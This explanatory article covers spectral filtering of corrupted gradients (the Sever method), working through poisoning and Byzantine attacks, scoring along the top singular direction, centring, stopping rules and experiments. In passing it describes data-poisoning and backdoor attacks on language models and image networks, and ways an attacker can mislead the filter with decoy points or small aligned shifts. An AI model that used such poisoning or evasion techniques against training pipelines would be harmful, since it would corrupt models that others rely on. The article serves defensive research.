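# Filtering corrupted gradients by their top singular direction: method, guarantees and failures

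## Why a few corrupted gradients can spoil training

Spectral filtering is a defence against corrupted data in machine learning. Most models learn by averaging many small corrections, one from each training example or participating computer, and a few bad corrections can skew the average. A spectral filter finds the direction in which the corrections spread out most, scores each one by how far it lies along that direction, removes those with the highest scores and repeats. The best-known version comes from *Sever*, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, first posted in 2018 and published in 2019. It is appealing because its guarantee does not weaken as models grow and its computing time can be reasonable, but the guarantee depends on conditions that real training sometimes fails to meet.

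### A training step is an average

A list w of d adjustable numbers, called parameters, determines a model's behaviour. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one training example. The gradient of that loss is a vector of length d whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. In linear regression, the model uses w·x to predict a number y from a list of features x. The loss on one example is ½(w·x − y)², and its gradient is x(w·x − y), the features multiplied by the error.

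A per-sample gradient is the gradient on one training example, or the update that one participant sends when many computers share the work. A training step takes n of them, g₁ to gₙ, and moves the parameters a short way against their average:

new w = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

A single corrupted gradient can move the average of n gradients by any amount, even though its weight is only 1/n. Adding a vector t·u to one gradient moves the average by t·u/n, and nothing limits t. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a participant who knows the other n − 1 gradients can make the average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the others. For example, if 99 participants each send the number 2, the hundredth can make the average −5 by sending −698. The same attack works for any fixed weighting, equal or not, that gives the attacker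 a nonzero weight.

### What the attacker may change

The corruption fraction ε is the share of gradients that may be arbitrary. Sever's theory uses the ε-contamination model, also known as strong contamination. First, n clean samples are drawn from the true distribution. An attacker then inspects all of them and replaces any εn with samples of their choice. The algorithm receives the resulting set with no labels showing which samples were replaced. The gradients the attacker leaves alone are called honest gradients.

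Peter Huber introduced an older, milder model in 1964, in which samples come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution and Q can be any distribution. Huber's attacker chooses Q without seeing the clean samples and can only add points, whereas the strong attacker can adapt to the samples and also delete some, as Kamath (2024) explains in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. An attacker who removes the honest gradients that point furthest in one direction shifts the mean of the rest before adding anything. The remaining gradients are also no longer independent samples, which complicates the proofs.

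Papers do not always use the names of these attack models consistently. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, cite Huber's model for a set-up in which the attacker knows the clean distribution and adapts freely. The difference between the models also matters when interpreting Sever's experiments, because Diakonikolas and colleagues proved their theorems against the strong attacker but ran their tests with added outliers only.

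More data does not solve the problem in either model. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain why this is true for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data. If two Gaussian distributions have means that differ by an amount proportional to ε, an attacker can contaminate each so that the two mixtures become identical. No algorithm can then tell which mean was the true one, however many samples it is given, so a defence can at best keep the error small.

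Corrupted gradients arise in two settings. In central training, one organisation gathers the data and runs the training, and the attacker plants poisoned examples in the data. The attacker controls the gradients only indirectly, because each gradient depends on the current parameters as well as the poisoned example. In linear regression, the gradient of a poisoned example always points along its feature vector x or in the opposite direction, but the attacker can make it arbitrarily long by choosing an extreme target y.

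A small number of poisoned examples can compromise a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents compromised each model to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data and their corruption fraction was therefore more than twenty times smaller.

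In federated learning, participants keep their data and send updates to a server, which averages them. A dishonest participant can ignore its data and send any vector. Lee and colleagues test their defence mainly in this setting because it gives the attacker the most power, and they cite successful attacks with as few as 5% of participants. Computer scientists call such participants Byzantine, a term for machines that may behave in any way. Blanchard and colleagues also list causes of Byzantine behaviour that don't involve malice, including stalled processes and skewed local data.

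### Spread, direction and bias

The bias of a defence is the Euclidean distance between the aggregate it outputs and the mean of the honest gradients. Whether a bias is large depends on how much the honest gradients vary, and they can vary more in some directions than in others.

When d = 2, each gradient can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. Centring shifts all the dots together so that their average is at the origin. To find the variance along a direction, we draw a line through the origin in that direction, project each dot perpendicularly onto it, and average the squared distances of the projected points from the origin. This variance is the same in every direction for a round cloud of dots, but for a cigar-shaped cloud it is largest along the cigar's length.

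In more dimensions, the centred gradient matrix G has n rows and d columns, and each row is one gradient minus the average. If u is a unit vector, the entries of Gu are the positions of the centred gradients along u. The variance along u is then ‖Gu‖²/n = uᵀΣu, where Σ = GᵀG/n is the covariance matrix. The largest variance over all directions is the spectral norm of Σ, written ‖Σ‖₂. The direction that attains it, called the top singular direction v, is the top right singular vector of G and the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. The honest variance bound, σ², is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients in any direction. A good defence should keep the bias within a modest multiple of σ that does not grow with d.

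In a two-dimensional example with 100 gradients, 90 are honest, with their average at the origin and a variance of 1 in every direction. The attacker places the other 10 at a single point four units above the origin, which raises the overall average by 0.4. The variance is now 0.9 horizontally and 2.34 vertically, so the top singular direction is vertical, toward the corrupted gradients.

Diakonikolas and Kane give the general argument for this. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the average by δ in some direction, those points must lie on average at least δ/ε out in that direction. They therefore add at least ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.6, more than the variance of the honest points. Corrupted points that scatter in random directions go undetected, but they largely cancel out and so shift the average little.

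Discarding gradients that lie far from the rest can work in two dimensions, but it fails in high dimensions because honest gradients also lie far from their mean. Suppose honest gradients have a variance of 1 in each of d coordinates. Their typical distance from the mean is then about √d. An attacker can place a fraction ε of the gradients at that same distance, all in one direction, and shift the average by about ε√d without being caught by a check on distance. Lee and colleagues note that d typically exceeds 2³⁰, about a billion, in modern networks. At that size, corrupting 1% of the gradients could move the average by more than 300 times the standard deviation of honest gradients in that direction.

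A harmful shift forces a large variance, but the variance can also be large without one. If five of the corrupted dots are four units up and five are four units down, the vertical variance is 2.5 but the average has not moved. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) describes how an attacker can use this. The attacker places a small fraction of the corrupted points far out on both sides of the mean, as a decoy, and the rest closer in at right angles to the decoy, where they pull the average. The top singular direction then points at the decoy and gives no information about the pull. A filter therefore has to recompute the direction after each removal.

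### From gradients to robust means

Training aims to lower the expected loss over the true distribution. At any fixed w, the gradient of this loss is the mean of the distribution from which the clean per-sample gradients are drawn. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues built their method on this observation in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018). Estimating the gradient when a fraction ε of the draws is arbitrary is therefore a robust mean estimation problem.

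An approximate gradient is often good enough. The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) shows this for a smooth, strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If the gradient at every step is wrong by at most α, the parameters still end up within a constant multiple of α of that point. Neural-network losses do not have this shape, and for them the theory guarantees only an approximate critical point, a parameter setting at which no small permitted move lowers the loss faster than a stated rate.

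*Robustness Meets Algorithms* dates robust mean estimation to 1960, when John Tukey showed that estimators then out of favour beat the standard ones on data that were only nearly Gaussian. In one dimension, the median works well. Tukey proposed a generalisation to higher dimensions in 1975. Each point is scored by the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the point with the highest score. Its error on Gaussian data depends on ε but not on the dimension d. However, it is NP-hard to compute and impractical beyond a handful of dimensions. *Robustness Meets Algorithms* reports no known case of anyone computing it for a moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions. Alternatives that are easier to compute, such as the median of each coordinate, have errors that can grow with √d.

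That was still the choice in 1997, when Huber, as quoted by Kamath, asked for methods that could handle "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". It remained the choice until 2016, when Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). The paper gave the first polynomial-time algorithms with error independent of dimension, including the filter. Lai and colleagues independently found an efficient method whose error grows only with √(log d), and reported that it ran on 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop. Klivans, Long and Servedio had already looked for outliers along high-variance directions in 2009, in work on learning linear classifiers. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) turned the 2016 theory into the practical mean estimator on which Sever relies.

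Two groups carried the idea over to training in 2018. Prasad and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with a robust one at every step of gradient descent. Sever instead trains to the end on all the data, filters once, and trains again on what is left. Its designers had noticed that filtering at every step rarely removed anything after the first few rounds, and that one round of filtering costs more than one step of descent. In federated learning, where new updates arrive each round, the server can filter the updates themselves and average the survivors. Sever's loop has four steps:

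1. Train on the current examples. Compute every per-sample gradient at the resulting parameters and subtract the average, which gives G.
2. Find the top singular direction v of G.
3. Give each gradient an outlier score τ, its squared projection on v. If the variance along v is below a stopping threshold ξ, keep the parameters and stop.
4. Otherwise remove some of the highest scorers and go back to step 1.

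## Scoring gradients along the direction of greatest spread

Sever reduces each gradient, however many entries it has, to a single number. The outlier score of gradient i is

τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)²

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at the fitted parameters ŵ, ḡ is the average of the current gradients and v is the top singular direction. Once G and v are known, a single multiplication, Gv, gives the position of every gradient along v, and squaring the positions gives the scores.

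Squaring the position discards its sign, which carries no information because if v is a top singular direction, so is −v, and software may return either. Some later methods keep the sign. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, projects a network's internal representations of its inputs onto the top singular vector and flags those whose signed projection is well above the mean. Unless something fixes the sign of v, this rule can flag representations on the wrong side of the mean.

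The average score is ‖Gv‖²/n, the variance along v. No other direction has a larger variance, so a low average score guarantees that the gradients are not widely spread in any direction. Kamath compares this property with the Tukey median, which must also be central in every direction but is far harder to compute. Because of this guarantee, the average score can also indicate whether more filtering is needed. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) uses the same score for linear regression inside a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and stops filtering once the average falls below a set multiple of a variance parameter.

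### The score in linear regression

Write rᵢ = ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ for the model's error on example i at the fitted parameters. The gradient of the loss ½rᵢ² is rᵢxᵢ. Ordinary least squares picks the ŵ at which these gradients add up to zero, so ḡ = 0, row i of G is simply rᵢxᵢ, and the score becomes

τᵢ = rᵢ² (xᵢ · v)²

A high score therefore requires a large error and features with a large component along v. For instance, an example with features (3, 4) and an error of 2 has gradient (6, 8), which has length 10. Its score is 100 if v = (0.6, 0.8), 36 if v = (1, 0), and 0 if v = (0.8, −0.6). An example that the model fits exactly scores 0, whatever its features.

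Because ŵ comes from training on the corrupted data, corrupted examples might pull the model toward themselves until their errors are small. This effect is limited because the gradients at ŵ sum to zero. If the honest gradients average m, the corrupted ones must average −m(1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 10%, that average is nine times as long as m and points the opposite way. If the corrupted gradients average close to zero, so do the honest ones, and ŵ is then near a point where training on the honest data alone could have stopped.

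This argument applies to the average of the corrupted gradients. Some corrupted examples can have zero gradients while others distort the fit, which is one reason to refit and score again after each removal.

### Why harmful gradients are both large and aligned

To affect the fitted parameters, Diakonikolas and colleagues argue, the corrupted gradients should be large in magnitude and should point systematically in one direction. An identity that Diakonikolas and Kane use in their proofs makes this exact. Let the honest gradients have mean μₕ and covariance Σₕ, and the corrupted ones mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The covariance of the whole set is then

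Σ = (1 − ε)Σₕ + εΣ_c + ε(1 − ε)(μ_c − μₕ)(μ_c − μₕ)ᵀ

The first two terms describe the scatter within each group, and the third describes the gap between their means. Plain averaging has a bias of b = ε‖μ_c − μₕ‖, so the third term equals b²(1 − ε)/ε along the line joining the two means. No term can be negative in any direction, so scatter among the corrupted gradients cannot cancel the third term.

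The factor (1 − ε)/ε is 19 when 5% of the gradients are corrupted and 99 when 1% are. A smaller group of corrupted gradients has to lie further from the rest to cause the same bias, so it adds more variance.

Large gradients do little harm if they are not aligned. Suppose 2,000 of 40,000 gradients in 400 dimensions are each shifted by a distance of 5 in independent random directions. The shifts mostly cancel, and the average moves by only about 0.006. They add about 0.003 to the variance in each direction, which is too little to notice. Aligned gradients also do little harm if they are small. If the same 2,000 gradients all move by 0.5 in one direction, the average shifts by 0.025 and the variance in that direction rises by about 0.012. A later section covers the separate problem of whether many such small shifts can add up over a training run.

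### An example in 400 dimensions

Now suppose the 2,000 shifts of length 5 all point in the same direction. Of the n = 40,000 gradients, each with d = 400 coordinates, 38,000 are honest and 2,000 (5%) are corrupted. The honest gradients are Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 1 in every coordinate. The corrupted gradients have the same random scatter plus the shift. The shifts move the average of all the gradients by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

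| | Honest gradients | Corrupted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Typical norm | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Average position along the shift, after centring | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| Average squared position along the shift | 1.06 | 23.6 |

The norms barely differ because the shift contributes only 25 to a squared length of about 425. Random scatter in the other coordinates makes up almost all the rest. The norms of honest gradients also vary by about 0.7, which is more than the gap between the two groups.

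Projecting onto the direction of the shift, by contrast, keeps the scatter of only one coordinate. The variance along that direction is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 2.19. Corrupted gradients score 1 + 4.75² on average, or about 23.6, and honest ones score 1 + 0.25², or about 1.06.

Given these averages, a filter that removed the 2,000 gradients with the largest norms would catch only about 400 corrupted ones, and the bias would fall from 0.25 to about 0.21. Removing the 2,000 with the highest scores would catch about 1,900 corrupted ones, and the bias would fall below 0.02.

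In practice the filter has to estimate the direction from the gradients. This works well with 100 gradients per dimension. Chance fluctuations raise the largest sample variance among directions unrelated to the shift to only about 1.21, and the computed v is within about seven degrees of the true shift. With far fewer gradients, chance fluctuations can hide the shift. A later section works through this failure using the same numbers.

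*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives a general condition for such separation. Two groups are ε-spectrally separable if some cut-off t along v leaves fewer than a fraction ε of the clean points beyond it and fewer than a fraction ε of the corrupted points within it. The paper proves that this holds if both groups have variance at most σ² in every direction and the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. In the example, that would require a shift of about 11. A shift of 5 is enough here because Gaussian data rarely fall far from their mean. A cut-off at t = 3 leaves about 0.4% of the honest gradients outside and 4% of the corrupted ones inside. The theorem requires a larger shift because it also covers distributions with heavier tails.

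Experiments on plain mean estimation match the arithmetic. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues corrupted 10% of Gaussian samples in 100 to 400 dimensions and measured how far each method's error exceeded that of the clean sample mean. This excess error grew with dimension for the ordinary mean, pruning of distant points, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) and a method based on random subsets. The spectral filter's excess error stayed close to zero. They used a large sample, with 400,000 points at 400 dimensions.

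### What goes wrong without centring

Without centring, the top singular direction v maximises the average squared projection of the gradients, which depends on both their spread and their mean. For a unit vector u, this average is uᵀΣu + (ḡ·u)². If the mean is long enough, the second term dominates and v points along the mean.

*An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) derives bounds under which the uncentred top eigenvector tends to line up with the mean. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) describes as a folk theorem the claim that this eigenvector and the mean are nearly equal when the mean is large. It shows that the centred and uncentred top directions coincide when the centred one is parallel to the mean.

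The damage shows up in the 400-dimensional example if every gradient gains a common component of length 3, at right angles to the shift. This component is the same for honest and corrupted gradients, so it can't help tell them apart, and it is short next to a typical norm of 20. Yet the uncentred v now lies within six degrees of the common component. Honest gradients score about 9.9 on average and corrupted ones about 13.0, but honest scores vary by about 6 from one gradient to the next, so the two groups overlap almost completely. Subtracting the average gradient removes the common component and restores the scores of 1.06 and 23.6.

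At an exact least-squares solution the average gradient is zero, so centring changes nothing. Centring matters when training stops early or a constraint holds the parameters away from the minimum. It matters most in federated learning, where participants' updates are supposed to share a direction, since that direction is how the model learns. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large parameters, is a milder case. The penalty adds the same vector to every gradient, so the centred gradients are the same whether or not the code includes it.

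The corrupted gradients shift the average that the filter subtracts, but as long as they are a minority, they remain farther from it than the honest gradients. If a fraction ε of the gradients is corrupted and has moved a distance s, the average moves εs. The honest group is then εs from the new centre and the corrupted group is (1 − ε)s from it, which is 19 times as far at ε = 5%. The shifted centre still reduces accuracy somewhat. For estimating means, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* recommends projecting on v first, then measuring distances along v from the median of the projections. This change takes little compute and gave lower error in the paper's tests.

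### Centring each class separately

In classification, a single average gradient for all the data is not enough. Sever's classification tests use a support vector machine, a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and y = −1 that penalises examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. A penalised example with features x has gradient −yx, and all other examples have gradient zero. The nonzero gradients therefore point opposite to the features in the +1 class and along them in the −1 class.

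At the fitted parameters, the gradients of the two classes roughly cancel. If the classes are equally large, their average gradients are therefore roughly equal and opposite, and the distance between them adds variance even in clean data. Suppose the class averages in the 400-dimensional example lie two units from zero on opposite sides, along a line at right angles to the shift. They add 4 to the variance along that line, for a total of about 5, compared with 2.19 along the shift. The top singular direction then runs from one class to the other, and honest and corrupted gradients both score about 5 on average.

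Subtracting each class's own average removes this difference. Diakonikolas and colleagues centred the gradients and removed points separately for each class, and report that this improved performance but do not say by how much. Deep networks have similar class structure. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) attributes the outlying eigenvalues in training to a weighted second-moment matrix of gradients, which it splits into parts for the class averages and for the scatter around them.

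Working class by class has a second benefit when the attacker concentrates on one label. Tran and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten equal classes. They found that 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor, which makes a network misclassify any image that carries a chosen mark. Those images are about 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of the class whose label they carry, so a given shift adds roughly ten times as much variance within that class as it does across the full training set.

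Their defence applies Sever's score to a network's internal representations instead of its gradients. In a test with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the norms of the clean and poisoned representations overlapped substantially, but their projections on the top singular direction were clearly separated. Centring matters because the mean is much larger than the shift caused by poisoning. For images labelled as birds, the mean representation had a length of about 79, and adding poisoned images of planes moved it by about 6. After centring, the poison raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second-largest only from 1,116 to 1,207.

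The choice of vectors to score matters as much as the formula. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison by scoring the raw images, because ordinary variation among them was too large. They also found that robust training methods from the same line of research as Sever did not reliably detect backdoored examples. This may be because small errors give small gradients in the regression formula, and a network that has learned to fit the poisoned examples makes only small errors on them. Later work on backdoors has continued to score representations. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) centres them separately for each label to find poisoned training data for models that process computer code.

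### Finding v without a d × d matrix

The textbook way to find v is to form the covariance matrix and compute its top eigenvector. This is easy for d = 400, where the matrix has 160,000 entries. For a million parameters, the matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Power iteration avoids the matrix. It starts from a random unit vector u and repeats two multiplications:

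1. Compute a = Gu, the list of n positions along u.
2. Compute Gᵀa, which adds up the centred gradients with their positions as weights, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new u.

Gradients that lie far out along u get large weights, so each round turns u further toward the direction in which the gradients spread most. A round takes about 2·n·d multiplications and needs only G and two short lists of numbers. The program can avoid storing G as a separate copy by subtracting ḡ·u from each product gᵢ·u.

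The number of rounds needed depends on the ratio of the second-largest variance to the largest. Each round multiplies the part of u perpendicular to v, relative to the part along v, by at most this ratio. In the 400-dimensional example the ratio is about 1.21/2.21, or 0.55, and 20 rounds bring u to within about a ten-thousandth of a radian of v. These rounds take 640 million multiplications, roughly a tenth of the number needed to form the covariance matrix directly.

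Convergence is slow when the two largest variances are almost equal, but an imprecise answer then does less harm, because u quickly settles among directions whose variance is close to the maximum. The filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* needs only approximations to the top eigenvalue and eigenvector. *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation* (Tropp and Webber, 2023) surveys faster methods that start from random vectors, including block Krylov iteration, which combines the results of successive multiplications instead of keeping only the last. The more powerful of these methods are useful when the singular values decline slowly. In Sever's experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used svds, a standard MATLAB function for computing a few singular vectors.

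If there are far fewer gradients than parameters, a second route is available. Let K = GGᵀ be the n × n matrix whose entries are the inner products of pairs of centred gradients. K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as GᵀG. If a is its top eigenvector, with length 1 and eigenvalue λ, then

v = Gᵀa/√λ and τᵢ = λaᵢ²

The second formula gives every score without computing v. For 100 participants and a million parameters, K has 10,000 entries. Filling it takes about 5 billion multiplications, since each pair needs computing only once. That is about as many as 25 rounds of power iteration on G. Finding the exact eigenvector of K then takes almost no time. With 40,000 gradients, however, K would have 1.6 billion entries, and power iteration on G is the better choice. For large neural networks, even storing n gradients becomes difficult, and a later section covers this problem.

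### Testing the score on ridge regression

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the score on linear models in 2018 and 2019, starting with ridge regression on two datasets. The first was synthetic, with 5,000 training points, 100 test points and 500 independent Gaussian features. Its targets were a linear function of the features plus a little noise. The second came from ChEMBL, a drug-discovery database, and had 3,084 training points, 1,000 test points and 410 features. The task was to predict protein activity.

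They designed the attack to make the model useless by driving its parameters to w = 0, so that it always predicts zero. If X is the matrix of clean features and y the list of clean targets, each of the n_bad corrupted points has

features Xᵀy/(α·n_bad) and target −β

where α and β are numbers the attacker chooses. At w = 0 the clean gradients add up to −Xᵀy and the corrupted ones to (β/α)Xᵀy. When α = β these cancel exactly, and w = 0 becomes the solution. The researchers also tuned α and β separately to fool particular defences, and added a small amount of random noise to the corrupted features.

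A calculation for the synthetic data shows how closely such points can resemble clean ones. It adds 500 corrupted points to the 5,000 clean ones, with α = β = 1 and a true parameter vector of length 1. Each corrupted point then has features of length about 10, compared with 22 for a clean point. Its error at w = 0 is 1, which is also typical of clean points. Its gradient has length about 10, while clean gradients have a root-mean-square length of about 22. By these measures, the corrupted points look ordinary or have smaller values than usual. But all 500 corrupted gradients are identical. Along the direction of the true parameters they lie at about +10, whereas the clean ones average −1 with a variance of about 2.

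Five of the six baselines differ from Sever in how they score a point, or in removing none. Writing r for the error, x for the features and g for the gradient, the scores are:

| Method | What it removes |
|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing |
| Covariate distance | Points with the largest ‖x − x̄‖ |
| Loss | Points with the largest ½r² |
| Gradient norm | Points with the largest ‖g‖ |
| Centred gradient norm | Points with the largest ‖g − ḡ‖ |
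| Sever | Points with the largest ((g − ḡ)·v)² |

The centred gradient norm is the most informative comparison because it uses the same vectors as Sever and differs only in ignoring the top singular direction, v. Diakonikolas and colleagues released code in which each filter is a separate file, so swapping filters leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

The sixth baseline, RANSAC, fits models to random subsets of the data and keeps the best, in the hope that some subset contains no corrupted points. This is unlikely in high dimensions. Fitting 410 parameters takes at least 410 points, and if a tenth of the data is corrupted, the chance of drawing that many clean points is less than one in 10¹⁸. The researchers chose RANSAC's best model by its test error, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still performed poorly.

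Each filter ran for four rounds and removed a fraction ε/2 of the points in each round, so it removed about twice as many points as the attacker had added. The researchers ran every defence three times on fresh attack points and took the median test error. They used clean data to set the strength of the ridge penalty and gave the filters the true value of ε. A real defender would have neither advantage, but every filter in the comparison had both.

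Sever did substantially better than the baselines against attacks tuned to beat them, once the corrupted fraction passed about 1.5% on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. Most baselines did worse than no defence, because they removed mostly good points and so gave the corrupted ones more weight. With 10% corruption on the drug data, Diakonikolas and colleagues report a mean squared test error of 1.42 for Sever and 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines, compared with 1.23 for a model trained on clean data. Corruption thus raised the error by 0.19 with Sever, 0.28 with the best baseline and 1.10 with the worst, so Sever's lead over the best baseline was modest. When the researchers instead tuned the attack to harm Sever as much as possible, its error remained fairly small.

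At low corruption levels on the drug data, every method had a lower test error than the model trained on clean data with no filtering. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a few natural outliers in the original dataset, which all the filters removed.

Histograms of the scores after the first fit, with 10% corruption, show why the baselines failed. When points are scored by covariate distance on the drug data or by loss on the synthetic data, the corrupted points lie well inside the range of the clean ones, so no cut-off could remove them without also removing a large share of the clean data. Sever's scores on the drug data put the corrupted points in the upper tail, where a cut-off can separate most of them from the clean points.

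## Removing high scorers, refitting and repeating

Honest gradients can also score high, so a filter's designer has to decide how many good gradients to lose to remove the bad ones. Some filters choose a cut-off at random, some remove a fixed share of the gradients in every round, and others gradually lower the weights of high scorers. All of them then find a new top singular direction, and Sever also retrains the model on what is left.

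### A random cut-off

In the version of Sever that Diakonikolas and colleagues analyse in their theorems, the filter uses a random cutoff. If the average score is above the stopping threshold ξ, the filter draws the cutoff T uniformly between 0 and the highest score, τ_max, and removes every gradient that scores T or more.

Gradient i goes if T lands at or below its score. T is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and τ_max, so

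P(the filter removes gradient i) = τᵢ/τ_max

If the highest score is 64, the filter removes a gradient that scores 16 with probability 1/4 and one that scores 1 with probability 1/64. Each round always removes the gradient with the highest score, so the procedure ends after at most n rounds.

The expected number of removals from any group is the group's total score divided by τ_max. In the 400-dimensional example, the 2,000 corrupted gradients have a total score of about 47,000, the 38,000 honest ones have about 40,000, and the highest score, τ_max, is about 66. If the filter acts, one round removes on average about 710 corrupted gradients and 610 honest ones.

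The average looks bad because low cut-offs remove many honest gradients. A cut-off of 1, for instance, removes about a third of them. But the highest honest score is about 19, so roughly seven draws in ten land above it and remove only corrupted gradients.

A fixed rule can do better when the shape of the honest data is known. The filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* finds a distance along v beyond which there are more points than honest data would allow, and removes everything past it. This requires a bound on the tails of the honest distribution, and a variance bound constrains the tails much less. Honest gradients could have a variance of 1 along v while one in a thousand of them lies 30 units out. A rule that always deleted the highest scorers might then delete those first. Random removal depends only on the total scores. If the corrupted gradients hold more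 than half of the total score, they also make up more than half of the expected removals. The next section proves that they hold more than half whenever the variance along v is high enough.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a variant that keeps the removal probability τᵢ/τ_max but applies it to each gradient independently instead of using one shared cut-off. Its results vary less, and its chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of corrupted points grows. In the example, it would remove close to 710 corrupted and 610 honest gradients every time. They suggest that the shared cut-off may still work better in practice. The expected number of mistakes, counting honest points removed and corrupted points kept, does not rise from round to round, so any chance of an unusually bad result must come with a chance of an unusually good one.

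### When to stop

The stopping rule printed in Sever's pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ. The proof needs a different rule, which compares the average score with a multiple of σ²:

stop if (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n ≤ ξ, where ξ = cσ²

Here n is the number of gradients still in the set. The printed rule cannot be right. Doubling every gradient doubles σ but quadruples every score, so a comparison with σ would depend on the units. The sum also grows with the amount of data. The scores of 40,000 clean gradients with a variance of 1 add up to about 40,000, so the filter would keep deleting them. Although 12σ appears in one place in the proof, the last step works only if the average score is at least 12σ², so c = 12 is enough.

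The proof in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019) uses a constant of 8, and the one in *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) uses 18. All of these constants set loose thresholds. In the 400-dimensional example, the variance along v is 2.19, so a filter with ξ = 12σ² would remove nothing and leave the whole bias of 0.25. With 5% corruption of this kind, it could miss a bias of up to about 0.76.

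A lower threshold is safe if the honest gradients are known to have the same variance in every direction and well-behaved tails. Diakonikolas and Kane set it at that variance plus a term that shrinks with ε. To keep the filter from deleting too much honest data at this threshold, they first set every score outside the top fraction ε to zero. In the example, this leaves about 1,900 corrupted and 100 honest gradients with nonzero scores. The expected removals in one round fall from 710 corrupted and 610 honest gradients to about 700 and 17.

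The right threshold also changes during training, because honest gradients spread out more when the parameters are poor. In Sever's synthetic regression data, the noise in the targets has a variance of 0.01, and we can take the true parameters to have length 1. Honest gradients then have a variance of 0.01 in every direction at the true parameters. At w = 0, where the attack tries to drive the model, their variance in the direction of the true parameters is 2.01, about 200 times as large. A filter with a threshold suited to the true parameters would delete honest data at w = 0, and one with a threshold suited to w = 0 would miss serious corruption near the solution.

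Diakonikolas and colleagues let σ grow with the distance from the best parameters. For strongly convex losses, they run Sever several times. Each run narrows the region that must contain the best parameters, and the next run searches only that region, with a smaller σ.

If σ is unknown, *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* runs the filter with a series of guesses for σ, each twice the last. Covering a thousandfold range takes about eleven runs. Su and Xu give an alternative stopping condition that requires only ε.

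### Fixed shares and gradual weights

In Sever's experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the fraction p of points with the highest scores in each round and stopped after r rounds, instead of using the random cut-off or the threshold. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover this version, but they found that it worked well. It is easy to program and does not require σ. However, it removes about the same number of points from a clean dataset as from a poisoned one, and it stops after r rounds even if the scores are still suspiciously high.

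Gradual weighting takes chance out of the procedure. In the scheme that Su and Xu adopt from Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, every gradient starts with weight 1. Each round multiplies gradient i's weight by

1 − τᵢ/τ_max

and discards any gradient whose weight has fallen to one half or less. The top scorer goes immediately. A gradient that keeps scoring a quarter of the maximum has weight 3/4 after one round and 9/16 after two, and drops out in the third. If at most a quarter of the gradients are corrupted and the honest ones satisfy the variance bound, the bias is always within a constant multiple of σ√ε. Sever's random rule offers its guarantee only with a probability of at least 9/10. Su and Xu's version pays for this certainty partly through its scores, which come from a pair of convex optimisation problems instead of a single singular vector.

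Lowering weights can also take many rounds. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) uses a filter that lowers the weights of the highest scorers, whose weights total 2εn, and proves that it stops within 6εn rounds. *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (2025) proves a limit of about 2εn rounds for a related filter. With 40,000 gradients and 5% corruption, these limits are 12,000 and about 4,000 rounds.

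Those are worst cases, but Diakonikolas and Kane report that reweighting typically takes about as long as in its worst case, whereas random filtering of poisoned real datasets usually takes a small, constant number of rounds. The difference matters a great deal for Sever because each round includes a full training run.

### Why the direction has to be recomputed

Scoring gradients along a single direction reveals only the corruption that lies along it. Suppose the 2,000 corrupted gradients in the 400-dimensional example form two groups. Group A has 1,200 gradients shifted by 6 in one direction, and group B has 800 shifted by 6 at right angles to it. Group A adds more variance, so v points almost exactly along its shift. Group A's gradients then score about 35 on average, while group B's score only about 1.3, slightly above the honest gradients' 1.03. After group A is removed, the refitted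 v points along group B's shift, and group B's average score rises to about 35.

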